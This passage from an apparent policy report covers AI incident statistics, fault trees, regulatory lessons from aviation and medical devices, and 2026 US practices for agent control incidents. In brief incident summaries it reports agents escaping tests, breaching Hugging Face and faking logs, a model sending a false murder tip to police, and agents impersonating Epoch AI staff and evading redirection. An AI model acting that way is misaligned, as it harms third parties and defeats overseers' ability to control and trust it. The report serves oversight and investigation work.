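The largest gap in the developers' lists is malicious use. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone account for 15% of the incidents. When developers did mention such risks, their descriptions were often vague. For example, the card for one text-to-video model listed the risk that it "outputs realistic faces", which is unlikely to prompt anyone to plan for fake videos in an investment scam.

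Researchers neglected different risks. Rao and colleagues also examined 967 risks from 43 published frameworks and found that 17% concerned malicious use but only 6% concerned misinformation. Socioeconomic and environmental harm made up 18% of the researchers' risks, more than four times its share of incidents. Rao and colleagues see this as foresight, because such harm develops slowly and seldom makes the news.

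These percentages are shares of a list, so they do not show how likely any particular model is to cause harm. The two lists also cover different systems, since most models on Hugging Face process language, while the incident database includes cars and warehouse robots. GPT-4o also made some mistakes, with an accuracy of 83% on risks that people had already classified. These mistakes are a reason to ignore the small gap for misinformation, but they could not explain the large gap for malicious use.

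An assessor can use incident records as a checklist. DoseDesk's supplier might learn about the risks of bias and wrong answers from the model card for Larch 3. With incident records, the supplier would also consider whether criminals could imitate the assistant to sell fake medicines. Assessors may soon need to check for misinformation in a similar way, because NIST's revised framework might not mention it, even though it accounts for 13% of recorded incidents.

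### Choosing a reference class

Suppose the supplier is assessing a new version, DoseDesk 3, and wants to estimate how often it gives a wrong dose that puts someone in hospital. The supplier needs a reference class, which is a set of past cases similar enough to be informative. System characteristics such as product, task and sector determine which cases belong in it. The table gives four possible classes with invented figures. The last column gives a 95% interval, the range of true rates reasonably consistent with each count.

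| Reference class | Incidents | Sessions | Rate per million | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoseDesk 3, questions about children | 1 | 200,000 | 5.0 | 0.1–28 |
| DoseDesk 3, all questions | 9 | 3 million | 3.0 | 1.4–5.7 |
| Other suppliers' medicine assistants | 100 | 50 million | 2.0 | 1.6–2.4 |
| All customer-service chatbots | 200 | 400 million | 0.5 | 0.4–0.6 |

The first class fits the hazard best, but one more incident would double its rate. The last class gives a precise but nearly useless figure, because most customer-service chatbots deal with parcels and refunds and never discuss medicine. The two middle classes are more useful, and an assessor can combine them.

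Mengesha and colleagues offer a way to tell when a class is too narrow. They define each question by who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which harmful event to count, and over what period. An incident that fits only some of these criteria is a partial match. If an analyst searches for teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's help, the deaths of adults in similar circumstances are partial matches. Many partial matches and few full ones suggest that the analyst should widen the question.

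Incident counts can be unstable even for a well-defined class. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching records for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But some of the 2025 records summarised many cases, and the 12 records together covered an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harmful conversations. Mengesha and colleagues advise against giving an estimate if experts' plausible range for a quantity spans more than a factor of 100.

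Choosing which characteristics define similarity is harder than counting the matches. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a tool that recommends past incidents to people assessing a new product. The tool checks whether the product and the incident share each of eight characteristics, compares their descriptions, and combines the results into a relevance score. A shared type of technology added the most to the score (a weight of 1.18), followed by application domain (1.06), scale of operation (0.94) and deployment setting (0.86). The way people interact with the product, such as by voice or text, added the least (0.49).

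Tang and colleagues trained the tool on relevance ratings from GPT-4o. The weights therefore reflect what GPT-4o rates as relevant, which may differ from what predicts failure. They also used GPT-4o to evaluate the results, and it rated the tool's choice above one based on text alone in 212 of 246 comparisons. On a sample of 50, its judgments matched a human rater's 86% of the time.

Individual cases from the test are more informative than the overall score. For a digital wallet, the tool recommended an incident in which users of a companion chatbot could see other people's private conversations. A class limited to finance would have excluded it. But for a business-intelligence product meant to trigger urgent decisions, the tool recommended an incident about ChatGPT's use of conversations as training data. Plain text comparison found a closer match, an insurer's system that had denied patients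 care. Both systems affected important decisions, which none of the eight characteristics recorded. After a study with 21 users, Tang and colleagues added 13 more characteristics, including existing safeguards and the vulnerable groups affected.

An assessor can also ask whether a characteristic affects the incident rate. In the two-country example, incidents were three times as common in high-autonomy sessions, but something else might explain this, such as agents doing riskier tasks. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) describes the E-value, which measures how strong the other explanation would have to be. For a threefold difference, the E-value is 3 + √(3 × 2), or about 5.4. To explain the whole difference, riskier tasks would have to be at least 5.4 times as common in high-autonomy sessions and make an incident at least 5.4 times as likely.

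### Updating an estimate

DoseDesk's supplier can base its first estimate on other suppliers' experience and adjust it as its own record grows. Other medicine assistants had 2 incidents per million sessions, which is a sensible starting estimate. Because those products use different models and safeguards, the supplier gives their record the weight of only 1 million sessions instead of 50 million.

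Statisticians can express this belief as a gamma distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible rate is. Two numbers define the curve. The first, the shape, works like a count of earlier incidents and is 2 here. The second, confusingly also called the rate, works like the number of sessions observed, in millions, and is 1 here. The average is 2 ÷ 1, or 2 incidents per million sessions, but the curve is wide, with 95% of its area between 0.2 and 5.6.

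DoseDesk 3 then has 9 incidents in 3 million sessions. To update the belief, the supplier adds the new incidents to the first number and the new sessions to the second:

estimate = (2 + 9) ÷ (1 + 3) = 2.75 incidents per million sessions

The result lies between the starting belief of 2 and the observed rate of 3, closer to the observed rate because the supplier's own 3 million sessions outweigh the 1 million behind the starting belief. The 95% range has narrowed to between 1.4 and 4.6. If the supplier had given the other products their full weight of 50 million sessions, DoseDesk's own record would hardly have changed the estimate, which would have been 2.1.

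Suppose next that people report only half of all incidents. Three million sessions then produce as many reports as 1.5 million would with complete reporting:

estimate = (2 + 9) ÷ (1 + 0.5 × 3) = 4.4 incidents per million sessions

This is less than double the earlier estimate because the starting belief already covered all incidents, reported or not. The share reported is often little more than a guess, and it may vary between groups of users. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) addresses this variation by giving each group its own reporting rate. The supplier should therefore show the estimate for several plausible shares.

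Wrongly classified reports, by contrast, make the estimate too high. If three of the nine incidents turned out to involve an allergy instead of a wrong dose, the estimate with full reporting would fall back to (2 + 6) ÷ (1 + 3), or 2. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* corrects for this in whole categories of incidents. When only 30% of the reports in a category belong there, its raw count greatly overstates how common the problem is.

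The calculation also assumes that incidents happen independently, which is often untrue. A faulty update to Larch 3 could cause several of the nine incidents in one afternoon. If the variance of the counts is three times what it would be for independent events, the supplier can roughly allow for this clustering by treating its record as 3 incidents in 1 million sessions. The estimate becomes 2.5 and the range widens to 0.8 to 5.1. Shared models make such clusters likely. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), Trout, Koyejo and colleagues report that over 80% of deployments depend on just three providers of general-purpose models.

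### What a clean record proves

If DoseDesk 3 had no incidents in 3 million sessions, its observed rate would be zero, but its true rate could still be well above zero. At a true rate of 1 incident per million sessions, the supplier would expect three incidents, and the chance of seeing none would be about 5% (e⁻³). Higher rates would make seeing none even less likely, so statisticians call 1 per million the upper 95% confidence limit. With no incidents, this limit is roughly three divided by the number of sessions.

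A product with 100 million sessions a year could have no reported incidents early on and still put 100 people in hospital each year, a rate of 1 per million sessions. If people report only half of incidents, the upper limit on the rate doubles to 2 per million. For a new product with 10,000 sessions and no reported incidents, the limit is 300 per million, so a claim of "no known incidents" means little without usage figures.

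The supplier can include its starting belief here too. The estimate would then fall from 2 per million to (2 + 0) ÷ (1 + 3), or 0.5 per million. It would not reach zero, however long the system ran without an incident.

### Adding severity

A rate counts a night in hospital and a death equally. Assigning each harm a number would solve this, but few people would agree on how serious a broken arm is relative to a lost job. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, try to avoid this disagreement by using only rankings. They took 816 expert annotations of incidents from the AIAAIC Repository, each giving the type of harm and the group affected. They then ranked nine groups by how serious they considered harm to each, with the general public at the top, workers fifth, and artists and content creators at the bottom.

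Each type of harm gets a score from 0 to 1, which is higher when the affected groups have a higher average rank. Political and economic harm scored 0.85, physical harm 0.73, and financial and business harm 0.51. Vei and colleagues conclude that political and physical harms most urgently need attention.

The method has a serious weakness as a measure of severity because it scores a type of harm by who the victims were and doesn't account for how badly they were hurt. A type of harm that affected only workers would score 0.50, and one that affected only the general public would score 0.94, even if the workers had died and the public had only been annoyed. The method also doesn't account for frequency, so a type of harm with two incidents can outrank one with 200.

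Vei and colleagues describe their ranking as illustrative and tested others. When they swapped neighbouring groups up to five times, the order of the harm types hardly changed. But across all possible rankings, the score for political and economic harm ranged from 0.13 to 0.86, so whoever ranks the groups can largely determine the result.

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) applies a related method to the MIT AI Incident Tracker, whose ratings concern the harm itself. These ratings are a better starting point, although a harm rated 4 is not necessarily twice as bad as one rated 2, and the tracker's two human reviewers agreed only modestly on severity. For a single product, giving a separate rate for each level of harm is simpler. Of DoseDesk's 2.75 incidents per million sessions, 2.5 might lead to a short hospital stay and 0.25 to lasting injury. Readers can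 then judge for themselves how much worse the lasting injury is.

### Tracing causes with a fault tree

Engineers cannot tell from an incident rate what to repair. They can find out by drawing a fault tree, a diagram that starts with a harmful event and works back to the failures behind it. An OR gate joins failures that could each cause the next event alone, and an AND gate joins failures that must all happen to cause it. Bell Laboratories introduced the method in 1962, and according to *JFTA-Bench* (2026) it now has an international standard, IEC 61025.

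For DoseDesk, the event at the top could be a child going to hospital after taking an adult dose. Below it is an AND gate with three conditions:

- The assistant recommends an adult dose, either because Larch 3 learned from an outdated leaflet (200 times per million sessions) or because DoseDesk's instructions do not make it ask the child's age (100 times).
- The safety filter misses the error, as it does one time in ten.
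- The parent does not notice, which also happens one time in ten.

The rate is (200 + 100) × 1/10 × 1/10, or 3 per million sessions. The tree also makes it possible to compare repairs. Halving the filter's misses would reduce the rate to 1.5, while correcting the leaflet would reduce it to 1.

This arithmetic is correct only if the failures are independent. If the filter also runs on Larch 3, it may have learned from the same leaflet and so may miss every error the leaflet causes. The rate would then be 21 per million, seven times higher. Incident reports should therefore name the model that a safeguard runs on as well as the one that the product runs on.

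A fault tree can include a model's poor performance as one of the failures. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) does this for an alert system that must recognise a sign, listing the model's mistakes separately from random hardware faults.

Incident reports alone are usually not enough to estimate how often a system gives wrong answers and how often those answers cause harm. An incident rate of 3 per million could mean 30 wrong answers per million, with one in 10 causing harm, or 300, with one in 100 causing harm. *Quantifying Automation Risk* recommends estimating the two rates separately, using tests before release or logs of near misses.

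Near misses also make it much easier to test a safeguard. Suppose the supplier improves its filter, and incidents fall from 9 in 3 million sessions to 2 in the next 2 million. The rate has dropped by two thirds, but a drop at least this large would happen by chance about one time in eight. In those 2 million sessions the assistant would have given about 600 wrong answers. If the filter now missed 30 of them, compared with 60 before, the improvement would be clear. Staff would need to check a sample of the answers that the filter let through, since its log records only the errors it caught.

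People outside the company seldom have such logs and can usually only infer likely causes, as Pittaras and McGregor (2022) acknowledge in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*. In *Root cause analysis of AI safety incidents*, Mylius demonstrated how language models could make such inferences from many reports. Finding possible branches of a tree this way takes little work, but it will miss causes that the press never reports. Ezell and colleagues give the example of faulty instructions to the people who rate a model's answers during training.

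The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) notes that fault trees become unwieldy for large systems and do not represent time well. Both problems are worse for agents, because an agent can choose its own sequence of steps, and an action that is safe before a pharmacist's check may be dangerous after it. A fault tree drawn from one incident will cover only the sequence the agent followed in that incident, and the agent may follow a different one next time.

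### Deciding when to reassess

Some changes to a system call for a new assessment even if nothing has gone wrong. If DoseDesk moves to another model, gains permission to place orders or loses its filter, it no longer belongs in the same reference class, and its old incident record becomes weaker evidence of its current risk. A company that records these characteristics with dates can start a review automatically when one of them changes.

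Incident counts can also trigger a review, preferably at a threshold chosen in advance. With 500,000 sessions a month and a rate of 2.75 incidents per million sessions, the supplier would expect one or two incidents a month. If the threshold were five incidents in a month, chance alone would trigger a review about once in six years. If the rate tripled, the count would reach the threshold in about four months out of ten. A lower threshold would detect an increase sooner but cause more false alarms.

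The most recent month will often look safer than it was because some of its incidents have not been reported yet. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) explains that databases usually record incidents by the date of the report, which can be months after the event. It uses a technique from epidemiology that estimates from past delays how many reports are still to come.

Mengesha and colleagues suggest choosing a response based on whether use and harm per use are rising or falling. If both are rising, the problem is "escalating" and needs urgent attention. If use is rising but harm per use is falling, existing safeguards may be working. If use is falling but harm per use is rising, the remaining users may need targeted protection.

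### New capabilities and unprecedented harm

Many people doubt that past incidents are much help in assessing AI systems that can do new things. Trout and colleagues, who include insurers and AI researchers, report that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, and they expect insurers' statistical models to lag behind. The worst incidents are also becoming more serious. In 2022 a chatbot invented a refund policy, and in 2025 there were wrongful-death cases. In Tang and colleagues' data, autonomous agents made up 1% of the products collected up to October 2024 and 18% of those added later, so a reference class of older products would contain few agents.

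Incident data provide no rate to update for a catastrophe that has never happened. Ten years without one would give a 95% upper limit on the rate of 0.3 a year, or about one catastrophe every three years. Even this weak limit assumes that the risk stayed constant, although the systems in the tenth year would be far more capable than those in the first. Sidhu and colleagues list forecasting new kinds of failure as an open problem.

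The objection is valid for overall rates but weaker for causes. An agent's ability to break into other companies' systems may be new, but the configuration error that connects a test to the real internet is an ordinary mistake. Companies can learn from earlier examples of that error regardless of what the next model can do.

Serious accidents also tend to have precursors, earlier and less harmful events that involve some of the same steps. In the Hugging Face breach, for example, agents escaped a test, attacked another company and faked some of their logs. A much worse event could include any of these steps. If reports describe the agents' permissions and safeguards, an assessor can study how often each step occurs and what stops it.

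Tests before release can provide evidence when there are no incidents yet. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers set prices using test scores, along with a system's specifications and safeguards, much as cyber insurers use the results of simulated attacks. If DoseDesk became an agent that orders medicines, its 3 million chat sessions would include no orders, but the supplier could run 2,000 simulated ones. If none went wrong, the upper 95% limit on the error rate would still be 1,500 per million orders. Lowering that limit to 3 per million would take a million simulated orders without an error. Tests of 2,000 orders can therefore reveal common failures but cannot rule out rare ones.

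The supplier could base its initial risk estimate on the test results and update it with data from real orders after release. This works only if the test and real-use data define a wrong order in the same way and describe the agent's autonomy, tools and permissions in the same terms. Otherwise the supplier might combine tests in which a pharmacist approved every order with real use in which nobody did. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) proposes common fields for tests and incident reports, with one record for each attempt at a task. None of the published material it reviewed contained enough information to estimate how likely loss of control was.

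Analysts can find some hazards without any incident history. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) recommends a method that starts by mapping who or what controls each part of a system. For the ordering agent, an analyst would ask who can cancel an order, what that person sees and whether they have enough time to act. If a pharmacist receives the list of orders only after the warehouse has shipped them, the analyst has found a hazard before anyone receives the wrong medicine.

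These methods still depend on someone imagining the right sequence of events, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can also underestimate the risk if one cause makes them all more likely, as when a filter is built on the same model as the product. For unprecedented catastrophes, it is usually more honest to report what is known about each step, and which safeguard would stop it, than to publish a single probability.

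## How regulators learn from incident reports

A supplier can study its own failures and repair its product, while a regulator that receives reports from many suppliers can warn all of them, order a recall or change the rules. Turning a report into a safer product takes several steps, and officials need different facts about the AI system at each one.

| Step | What officials decide | System information they need |
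|---|---|---|
| Triage | Which reports to read first | Product, release status, severity of harm, and whether the system is still running |
| Investigation | What happened, and in what order | Model version, instructions, tools, permissions and logs from the day of the incident |
| Finding about cause | Whether the fault lies in the model, the product or the deployment | The same facts about similar systems that did not fail |
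| Warning or recall | Who has to act, and on which versions | Every product that contains the faulty part, and who uses it |
| Changed rule or standard | Which systems the new rule covers | What the failed systems have in common, such as a task or a missing safeguard |
| Check on the change | Whether failures became rarer | Version and date of each incident, and exposure before and after |

Suppose three pharmacy assistants run on the same model, Larch 3, and two of them recommend adult doses for children. To find the cause, investigators need to know how the third one differs. If it asks for the child's age before answering and the other two don't, that difference probably explains part of the failure. Incident reports alone would not reveal this, because people don't file them about assistants that worked.

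The regulator could then make the two suppliers withdraw their products. Other firms may have built on Larch 3 without any reported problem so far, and perhaps only its developer has a list of these firms. Timing can also make it hard to tell whether a new rule worked. If the developer replaces Larch 3 with Larch 4 in the month the rule takes effect, either change could explain a later fall in wrong doses.

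Triage is the step that authorities can improve most easily, by changing their forms. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which collects reports of cyberattacks, has revised its form to remove duplicate questions and help analysts decide which reports to read first (Pogorelec, 2026, *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*). The form now uses MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). If two hospitals select the same unusual techniques, an analyst can suspect a single attacker even though neither hospital knows about the other's attack.

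California is still working out its own approach. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's SB 53, treats how the state triages incident information as one of the early design choices that will shape its management of AI risks for years.

### Aviation

Aviation authorities sort accidents and less serious events with a shared taxonomy from the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency. One of its categories is "controlled flight into terrain", in which the crew unknowingly fly a working aircraft into the ground. The taxonomy also has fields for details such as the aircraft type and the phase of flight. EU law requires national databases to use a compatible format. It also requires an airline that finds a safety risk in an event to send the authority its preliminary analysis within 30 days and, normally, its final results within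 three months.

NASA's confidential reporting system gives pilots a personal reason to report incidents. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days will normally avoid a fine or suspension, even if the aviation regulator, the FAA, learns of the violation in another way.

The FAA set up that system after a crash that an earlier warning might have prevented. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew thought their approach clearance allowed them to descend at once to 1,800 feet. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. The FAA then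 required pilots cleared for an approach to keep to their last assigned altitude until they reach a published part of the route.

In June 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing 228 people. Ice crystals had blocked its pitot probes, the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew lost control. Airlines had already reported losing airspeed readings on other Airbus A330 and A340 aircraft. Because the records included the make of the probe, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency could compare manufacturers, and it concluded that Thales probes were more susceptible to icing than Goodrich probes. By the end of August, it had required airlines to fit Goodrich probes in at least two of the three positions on the affected aircraft.

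The make of the probe connected events at different airlines, as the name "Larch 3" would connect failures in different products. But the case also shows the limits of good records, because authorities and manufacturers knew about many of the earlier events, yet replacing the probes became mandatory only after the crash.

The NTSB is separate from the FAA and cannot make rules. It sends recommendations to the Department of Transportation, which has 90 days to respond in writing, and the NTSB then publishes its opinion of the response. An investigator with no rules of its own to defend can more easily conclude that a rule was at fault. US law also keeps the board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, although lawyers can use the underlying facts.

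Regulators could copy much of this for AI, but four differences would make it less effective:

- Aircraft designs change slowly, and the changes need approval. A supplier can replace the model behind a chat assistant overnight.
- Airliners all do much the same job, so a category such as "controlled flight into terrain" makes sense for every airline. Larch 3 might answer questions about medicines, write novels and check contracts, and those failures have little in common.
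- Airliners must carry flight recorders that store specified measurements. AI companies mostly decide for themselves what to log. A proposal summarised in *The need for an effective AI incident reporting framework* mentions flight recorders as a reason to explore automated data collection for AI.
- Pilots report their own mistakes to protect their licences, and they share the danger with their passengers. For an AI incident the reporter is usually a company, which has to consider its customers, investors and competitors.

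The speed at which AI changes also affects what an investigation should look for. NTSB investigations commonly take one to two years, and if an AI investigation took that long, the developer may have withdrawn the model before it ended. A finding about that model's training could be out of date by the time it was published, but a finding about an ordinary mistake in a test set-up would still be useful.

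### Medical devices

Medical devices are a closer comparison because many already contain AI. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which publishes reports in a database called MAUDE. Researchers have used the database to study devices based on machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data.

Lyell, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *More than algorithms*, analysed 266 events reported between 2015 and October 2021. They judged whether each problem came from the device or from the way someone used it, and classified the consequences. About 16% of the events involved actual harm, and another 66% were hazards that could have led to harm. Problems with the data going into the device, such as a poor image, contributed to 82% of the events, so an investigator who examined only the algorithm would have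 missed most of what went wrong. Only 7% of the events were problems of use, but these were about four times as likely to involve harm. The exact ratio is uncertain because there were fewer than 20 such events.

In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), Handley, Krevat and colleagues reviewed 429 reports about AI-enabled devices to determine whether the AI had contributed to the event. It possibly had in 108 of them (25%), and another 148 (34%) did not contain enough information to tell. The true share of events to which AI contributed could therefore be as high as 60%. That range is too wide for the FDA to tell from these reports whether AI was making devices safer or more dangerous.

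The largest of these studies, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), covered about 950 devices the FDA authorised from 2010 to 2023. Babic and colleagues concluded that the reporting system was insufficient for assessing their safety and effectiveness. One reason is that an AI device can gradually get worse when its patients or input data change. Suppose a hospital buys new scanners, and software that finds tumours begins to miss 6% of them instead of 4%. Each missed tumour looks like an ordinary error, so no single one would prompt a doctor to report the decline.

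The form used for these reports suits physical products. It has fields for the brand, manufacturer, and model and serial numbers. It had no dedicated fields for whether AI contributed, which version of the algorithm was running, what data it received, or how its output differed from the correct answer. Researchers had to identify AI-enabled devices from other FDA records and then search the free text for clues.

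The FDA is better placed to learn from recalls, because each authorised device has a known manufacturer and an authorisation number. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices with recall records and found 182 recalls involving 60 of them. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, so a regulator with few staff could reasonably prioritise reports about newly authorised devices.

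The comparison between medical devices and general-purpose AI fails mainly because a device has a defined purpose. The FDA authorises a device for a stated use, often by trained staff, and can approve a plan for future software updates in advance. Nobody authorises a general chatbot for each subject its users might raise. If a nurse asks a chatbot about a dose and gets a wrong answer, there may be no medical device to report.

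### Who should investigate AI incidents

The September 2026 brief from GovAI identifies two gaps in the EU's reporting rules. They do not require an independent external investigation of an incident, and they do not require developers to share the lessons routinely with the rest of the industry. GovAI's recommendations on near misses and safe harbours concern what arrives at the authority. Four others concern what should happen next:

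- independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
- more reliable attribution of agents, so that people can tell whose agent did something
- rules on which data developers must preserve
- plans from developers to fix each failure, with someone checking that they carry them out and that the lessons reach other companies

The proposals depend on one another. An investigator cannot establish a cause if the developer has deleted the logs, and a victim cannot send a complaint to the right company without knowing whose agent was responsible. The last proposal covers the steps that are easiest to neglect, because they usually come after public attention has moved on.

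For now, developers choose their own investigators. OpenAI let METR examine the Hugging Face breach, and GovAI says that the limited, voluntary investigations of such incidents have produced concrete lessons, but that their narrow scope left important questions open. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that critics think OpenAI and Anthropic rely too much on a small group of little-known organisations such as METR and Redwood Research. The critics ask why the companies do not hire established cybersecurity firms. Those firms would be good at reconstructing how an agent got into a network, but they may have less experience of working out why a model ignored signs that the network was real. A serious investigation probably needs both skills, and it also needs an investigator whose access does not depend on the company's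 consent.

Members of the US Congress have proposed public bodies for this work. Senator Ed Markey's bill would create a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and failures of oversight at companies such as OpenAI (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). A later bipartisan bill would create a review board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

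The United States tried something similar with the Cyber Safety Review Board, which examined major cyberattacks starting in 2022. The board had no power to compel companies to give evidence, and the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025. An AI board would be stronger if Congress established it by law and gave it the power to demand evidence.

White reports in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* that, at a hearing on 2 December 2026, members of the subcommittee suggested that existing laws might already provide suitable means of enforcement. That may be true of some crimes committed with AI, but it is doubtful when an agent acts without instructions. Fischer and Presta explain that the main US hacking law requires proof that someone intentionally gained unauthorised access, and when an agent acts by itself there may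 be no such person. An investigative board, by contrast, can find the cause of an incident without first identifying a culprit.

### The October 2026 US practices

The federal guidance that defines a "control incident" also sets out what companies should do about one. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA) group them into five stages:

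| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Design technical controls; get staff and the organisation ready to respond |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; test and secure the monitors |
| Respond | Collect, keep and analyse evidence; shut down undesired activity |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work |
| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify government; share information publicly |

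The agencies advise companies to give an agent only the access it needs for its task, limit its network connections to an approved list where possible, and assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. Companies should also run drills and find independent external auditors. As Hoefer summarises the advice, they should respond to an incident by reconstructing what the agents did, analysing the root cause and writing an after-action report. Johnson adds that the agencies want executives personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project.

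These steps would produce most of the evidence that an investigator needs. They would be less useful for comparing companies, because each company would set its own criteria and severity scores for incidents. The agencies list severity scoring as an area for future work. Until they settle on a common scale, two developers could rate similar incidents "moderate" and "severe", and the scores would do little to help an official choose between the two reports.

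A shared list of agent behaviours, like the one ATT&CK provides for cyberattacks, would also help. The NSA's announcement of the practices (2026) gives three examples of harm or disruption: unsanctioned network activity, moving sensitive data to unauthorised systems, and breaking into systems through their vulnerabilities. These would cover the Hugging Face breach but would be a poor fit for the false murder tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police.

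That incident also shows why detection matters. The model sent the tip in July, but Anthropic didn't discover it until late September and told the police in early October. Even a rule requiring notice within 24 hours of discovery would have saved only days. The agencies recommend that companies create channels for outsiders to report problems to them. The police could have used one in July, but only if they had known that an AI model sent the tip and which company ran it. Better attribution, as GovAI proposes, would make these channels far more useful.

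The agencies warn against relying solely on AI systems to monitor agents. Johnson reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that developers had come to rely almost solely on them, because there is too much activity for people to read. People can still check samples of that activity, including some that the monitors passed as harmless. Incident reports should state whether a monitor, an employee or an outsider noticed the problem. If outsiders kept finding problems that the monitors had missed, regulators would have good evidence for a stricter standard.

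The practices are a first version. A NIST workshop in May 2026 had more than 400 participants, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists evidence collection, information sharing and how to divide responsibility between developers, deployers and users among the topics for future work.

### What incident reports have changed so far

In one clear case, officials pooled incidents involving an AI system and a product changed as a result. In August 2021 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, began investigating Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, after a series of crashes into stopped emergency vehicles. Its staff reviewed 956 crashes and concluded that the system did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than 2 million cars in the United States for a software update that added warnings and controls. In April 2024 NHTSA opened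 another investigation into whether the update was adequate, because cars that had received it were still crashing.

This sequence includes triage, investigation, a finding, a recall and a check. It worked because NHTSA knew which cars had the system, could obtain data about individual crashes, and could tell whether a car had received the update. The recall still came more than two years after the investigation began.

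For general-purpose models, the changes that are easiest to trace began with single, well-publicized incidents. US Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler proposed security standards for AI agents after the Hugging Face breach (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). The October practices followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed that models had escaped from tests. According to Matias and Zhang, the OpenAI case led other developers to look for similar incidents, and they quickly found some. A single report can therefore have a large effect if other companies read it and search their own records.

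*Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes a smaller case, in which the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task in October and told them never to stop. The agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, for benchmark answers that did not exist, and impersonated Epoch's staff. Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, but they twice found their way back to the real one. Both organisations published accounts, and Epoch proposed a standard under which evaluators would obtain informed consent before a test, monitor it actively and report fully afterwards.

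Neely argues that markets tend to create safety records first and that regulators later adopt what works, as happened with ships and electrical appliances. Both organisations knew that the other might publish, so both had a reason to be candid. That pressure is absent when the affected party is a parent with a sick child, or when nobody outside the company notices anything.

Regulators can learn quickly from one vivid incident, but it can lead them to fix the wrong thing. If ten AI agents escaped from tests, one by an ingenious new attack and nine because of a wrong network setting, the ingenious attack would probably dominate the news, but a rule about network settings would prevent more escapes. Regulators would know this only if they had all ten reports and each one described the cause and the safeguards.

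### Fear of liability

The October practices make candour legally riskier, because a root-cause analysis reveals more than a short notice to an authority. If companies expect the analysis to be used against them, their lawyers may advise them to investigate less or write less down.

Aviation rules protect investigators' conclusions and pilots who report, but they do not hide the facts of a crash from its victims. An AI law could make a similar compromise by keeping a company's voluntary analysis out of lawsuits for damages while leaving its logs available to courts. The parents of the two children could then still prove that DoseDesk recommended an adult dose, but they could not quote the supplier's admission that its engineers should have tested for this.

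That is a real loss for the parents, and it is acceptable only if the public gets something in return. Companies should therefore be protected only if they report promptly and completely, and they should lose that protection if they concealed an incident or deleted their logs. GovAI's proposal to begin with pilot schemes is sensible, because nobody knows how much more AI companies would disclose if they were protected. A pilot could compare the number and detail of reports before and after the protection began.

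### Too many reports and too few analysts

The FDA receives more than 2 million reports about medical devices each year. An AI authority with far fewer staff could not handle that many, but it could manage a narrower reporting duty. Johnson reports that many of the developers' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of test escapes may have happened in the summer of 2026. If an authority received 5,000 reports of control incidents and near misses a year, and an analyst could read ten a day, the first reading would take 500 working days, which is a year's work for between two and three full-time analysts. Investigations would take much more time, but few reports would need one.

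Collecting reports without analysing them is a greater danger than collecting too many. The confidential aviation system avoids this by having experienced analysts, including former pilots and air traffic controllers, read the reports. They can alert the FAA or a manufacturer to a hazard, and NASA publishes a monthly bulletin of lessons. The studies of MAUDE suggest that when reports lack enough usable detail, outside researchers have to work out years later whether AI was even involved. Lawmakers who create a reporting duty should therefore fund analysts in the same law. They could also require the authority to publish what it did about the reports, much as the Department of Transportation must respond to the NTSB. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) similarly criticised the United States for having no concerted policy effort to compile AI incidents and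 use the data for safety policy.

### Secrecy and exchange between countries

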